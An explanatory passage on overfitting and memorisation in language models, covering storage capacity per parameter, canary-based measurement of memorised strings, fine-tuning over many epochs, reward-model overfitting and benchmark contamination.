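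Stronger regularisation, such as higher weight decay, can reduce overfitting when training data is limited. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the estimated overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that, with 200 million tokens of training data and ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When weight decay was tuned for each size, up to about 30 times the usual strength, larger models once more did better than smaller ones.

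In all these studies, ordinary held-out text was enough to detect the overfitting. Pretraining corpora are so large that setting aside a few million tokens barely shrinks the training set, so researchers rarely need cross-validation to estimate the average loss.

### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training small models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model gives sequence $x_i$ a probability of $p(x_i)$, the amount it has stored about $n$ sequences is

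$$704\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i) \quad \text{bits}$$

The total information a model stores about $n$ sequences, in bits, is zero if it has learned nothing and $704\,n$ if it predicts every token with certainty. As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

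Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a random-label test modelled on Morris and colleagues' test and found about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of models. All these estimates measure how much the models stored during training, and better training might store more.

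Even the highest estimate rules out memorising a modern pretraining corpus. Suppose each token carries 5 bits that a model can't predict from general knowledge of the language, which is about the lowest loss that Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model trained on their 200 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the comparison is:

| Parameters | Training text | Information in the text | Storage capacity |
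|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text | 75 trillion bits | 29 billion bits |
| 300 million | 200 million tokens of pretraining text | 1.0 billion bits | 1.1 billion bits |
| 7 billion | 400 fine-tuning examples of 10,000 tokens | 20 million bits | 25 billion bits |

The model in the first row is the size of a real one that Morris and colleagues give as an example. It could store about 0.04% of its corpus, or 0.1% if a better model left only 2 bits per token unexplained. It has nearly 1,900 training tokens for every parameter, so it isn't overparameterised. The model in the second row could just about memorise all its training data, and the third has more than a thousand times the capacity it would need to do so.

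Morris and colleagues also tested whether a model's loss on a piece of text reveals if the model trained on it. They scored the test with F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing gets 0.5. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the test scored 0.96 when the model had trained on about 0.8 tokens per parameter, and 0.55 when it had trained on about 7. They predict that with 100 or more tokens per parameter, the test would do no better than guessing on an average piece of text. Losses on most training text would then look like losses on new text.

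### Rare strings and the Secret Sharer

That result applies to average text. A model too small to store its whole corpus can still memorise particular strings, as *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed with a small network that predicted text one character at a time. The network had about 600,000 parameters and trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about a sixth of that text after compression.

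The researchers inserted one sentence containing a made-up social security number into the training data and stopped training when validation loss was lowest. The network completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits.

To measure such memorisation, they inserted a random string, called a canary, such as "The random number is 281265017". They then ranked it by probability among all the strings $\mathcal{R}$ they might have inserted instead. Its exposure is

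$$\log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

With a billion possible numbers, exposure ranges from 0 for the least likely to about 30 for the most likely. In one run, the canary's exposure was 3 after one epoch, which put it in the top eighth, and 8 after three epochs, which put it in the top 1/256. In another run, on a smaller sample, exposure peaked at epoch 10, when the loss on test text reached its minimum, and the canary ranked first from then on. A developer watching for test loss to rise would have had no warning of the memorisation. Dropout and weight decay did not prevent it either.

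The amount of other text in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorises a sequence. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on more than a billion sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising a canary that appeared once. A canary that appeared 10,000 times became about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, but the researchers still could not extract it.

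### Fine-tuning to a perfect fit

Fine-tuning recreates the conditions of the image experiments, in which a large network trains on a small dataset for several epochs. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of epochs used in published work, including two for Olmo 3, two to three for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for LIMO.

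Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions written by other models. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. Training accuracy in the table is the percentage of tokens in the training solutions that the model predicted correctly, given the tokens before them. Benchmark accuracy is an average over two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

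| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B, training | Olmo3-7B, benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, training | Qwen3-4B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 88.5 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 96.1 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small dataset worked much better than training once on a large one. They suggest stopping when accuracy on the training tokens stops rising, which worked well for Olmo3-7B. But the smaller Qwen3-4B did best before it had fitted every training token. Between 32 and 128 epochs, its benchmark accuracy fell by almost half while its training accuracy stayed at 100%.

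Held-out loss was also misleading, but in the opposite direction. For Olmo3-7B, the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially with more epochs while benchmark accuracy improved. A model can solve a problem by a different route from the held-out solution, and the loss penalises it for every difference. Accuracy also improved partly because the model learned to finish its answers, which it did only 24% of the time after one epoch but 89% after 32. Developers who fine-tune a model for reasoning therefore need held-out problems with checkable final answers, as well as held-out text.

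Training on solutions with wrong final answers did little harm. With 6,400 updates over 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on the science questions after training on wrong solutions and 23.4% after training on right ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. Such a solution may also contain many correct steps, unlike a photograph whose only label is wrong. So a developer who found and deleted these examples might gain nothing.

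### Reward models

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. If the scores are $r_{\text{preferred}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})}}$$

and the training error is the share of pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. This is ordinary classification with two labels, so a large enough model can memorise mistaken preferences just as an image network memorises wrong labels.

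A model can overfit within one epoch. For InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and used the rankings to train a reward model. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

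Public, controlled measurements of how reward models' training and held-out accuracy change over several epochs are hard to find. There also seems to be no good test of how well cross-validated predictions find wrong preference labels. The k-fold procedure should carry over to preference data if all the pairs from one prompt go into the same fold, but the results would be harder to interpret. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, one person's label will often differ from the held-out prediction even though nobody made a mistake. Several judgements of the same pair would help to distinguish errors from differences of taste.

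### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers appear in a model's training data, which is known as contamination, the model's error on them can fall to zero for the same reason as any other training error.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions of a certain kind. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it will score 67%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that seven of those points came from memory.

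Large language models have ample capacity to memorise benchmarks, because benchmarks are tiny. A thousand questions of 200 tokens each contain about a million bits at 5 bits per token, or 0.003% of what a model with 8 billion parameters could store. Whether the model memorises them depends largely on how often they appear in its training data, and people copy popular benchmarks to many websites. Developers can search the training data for exact matches, as Chai and Xiong did before measuring held-out loss, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Gradient measurements by Kazdan and colleagues suggest that training on these becomes more like training on exact copies as models improve.

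The most direct way to check whether a model has memorised a benchmark is to test it on new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 problems similar in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to show larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised those problems. The relationship was only moderate, so memorisation probably doesn't account for the whole difference.
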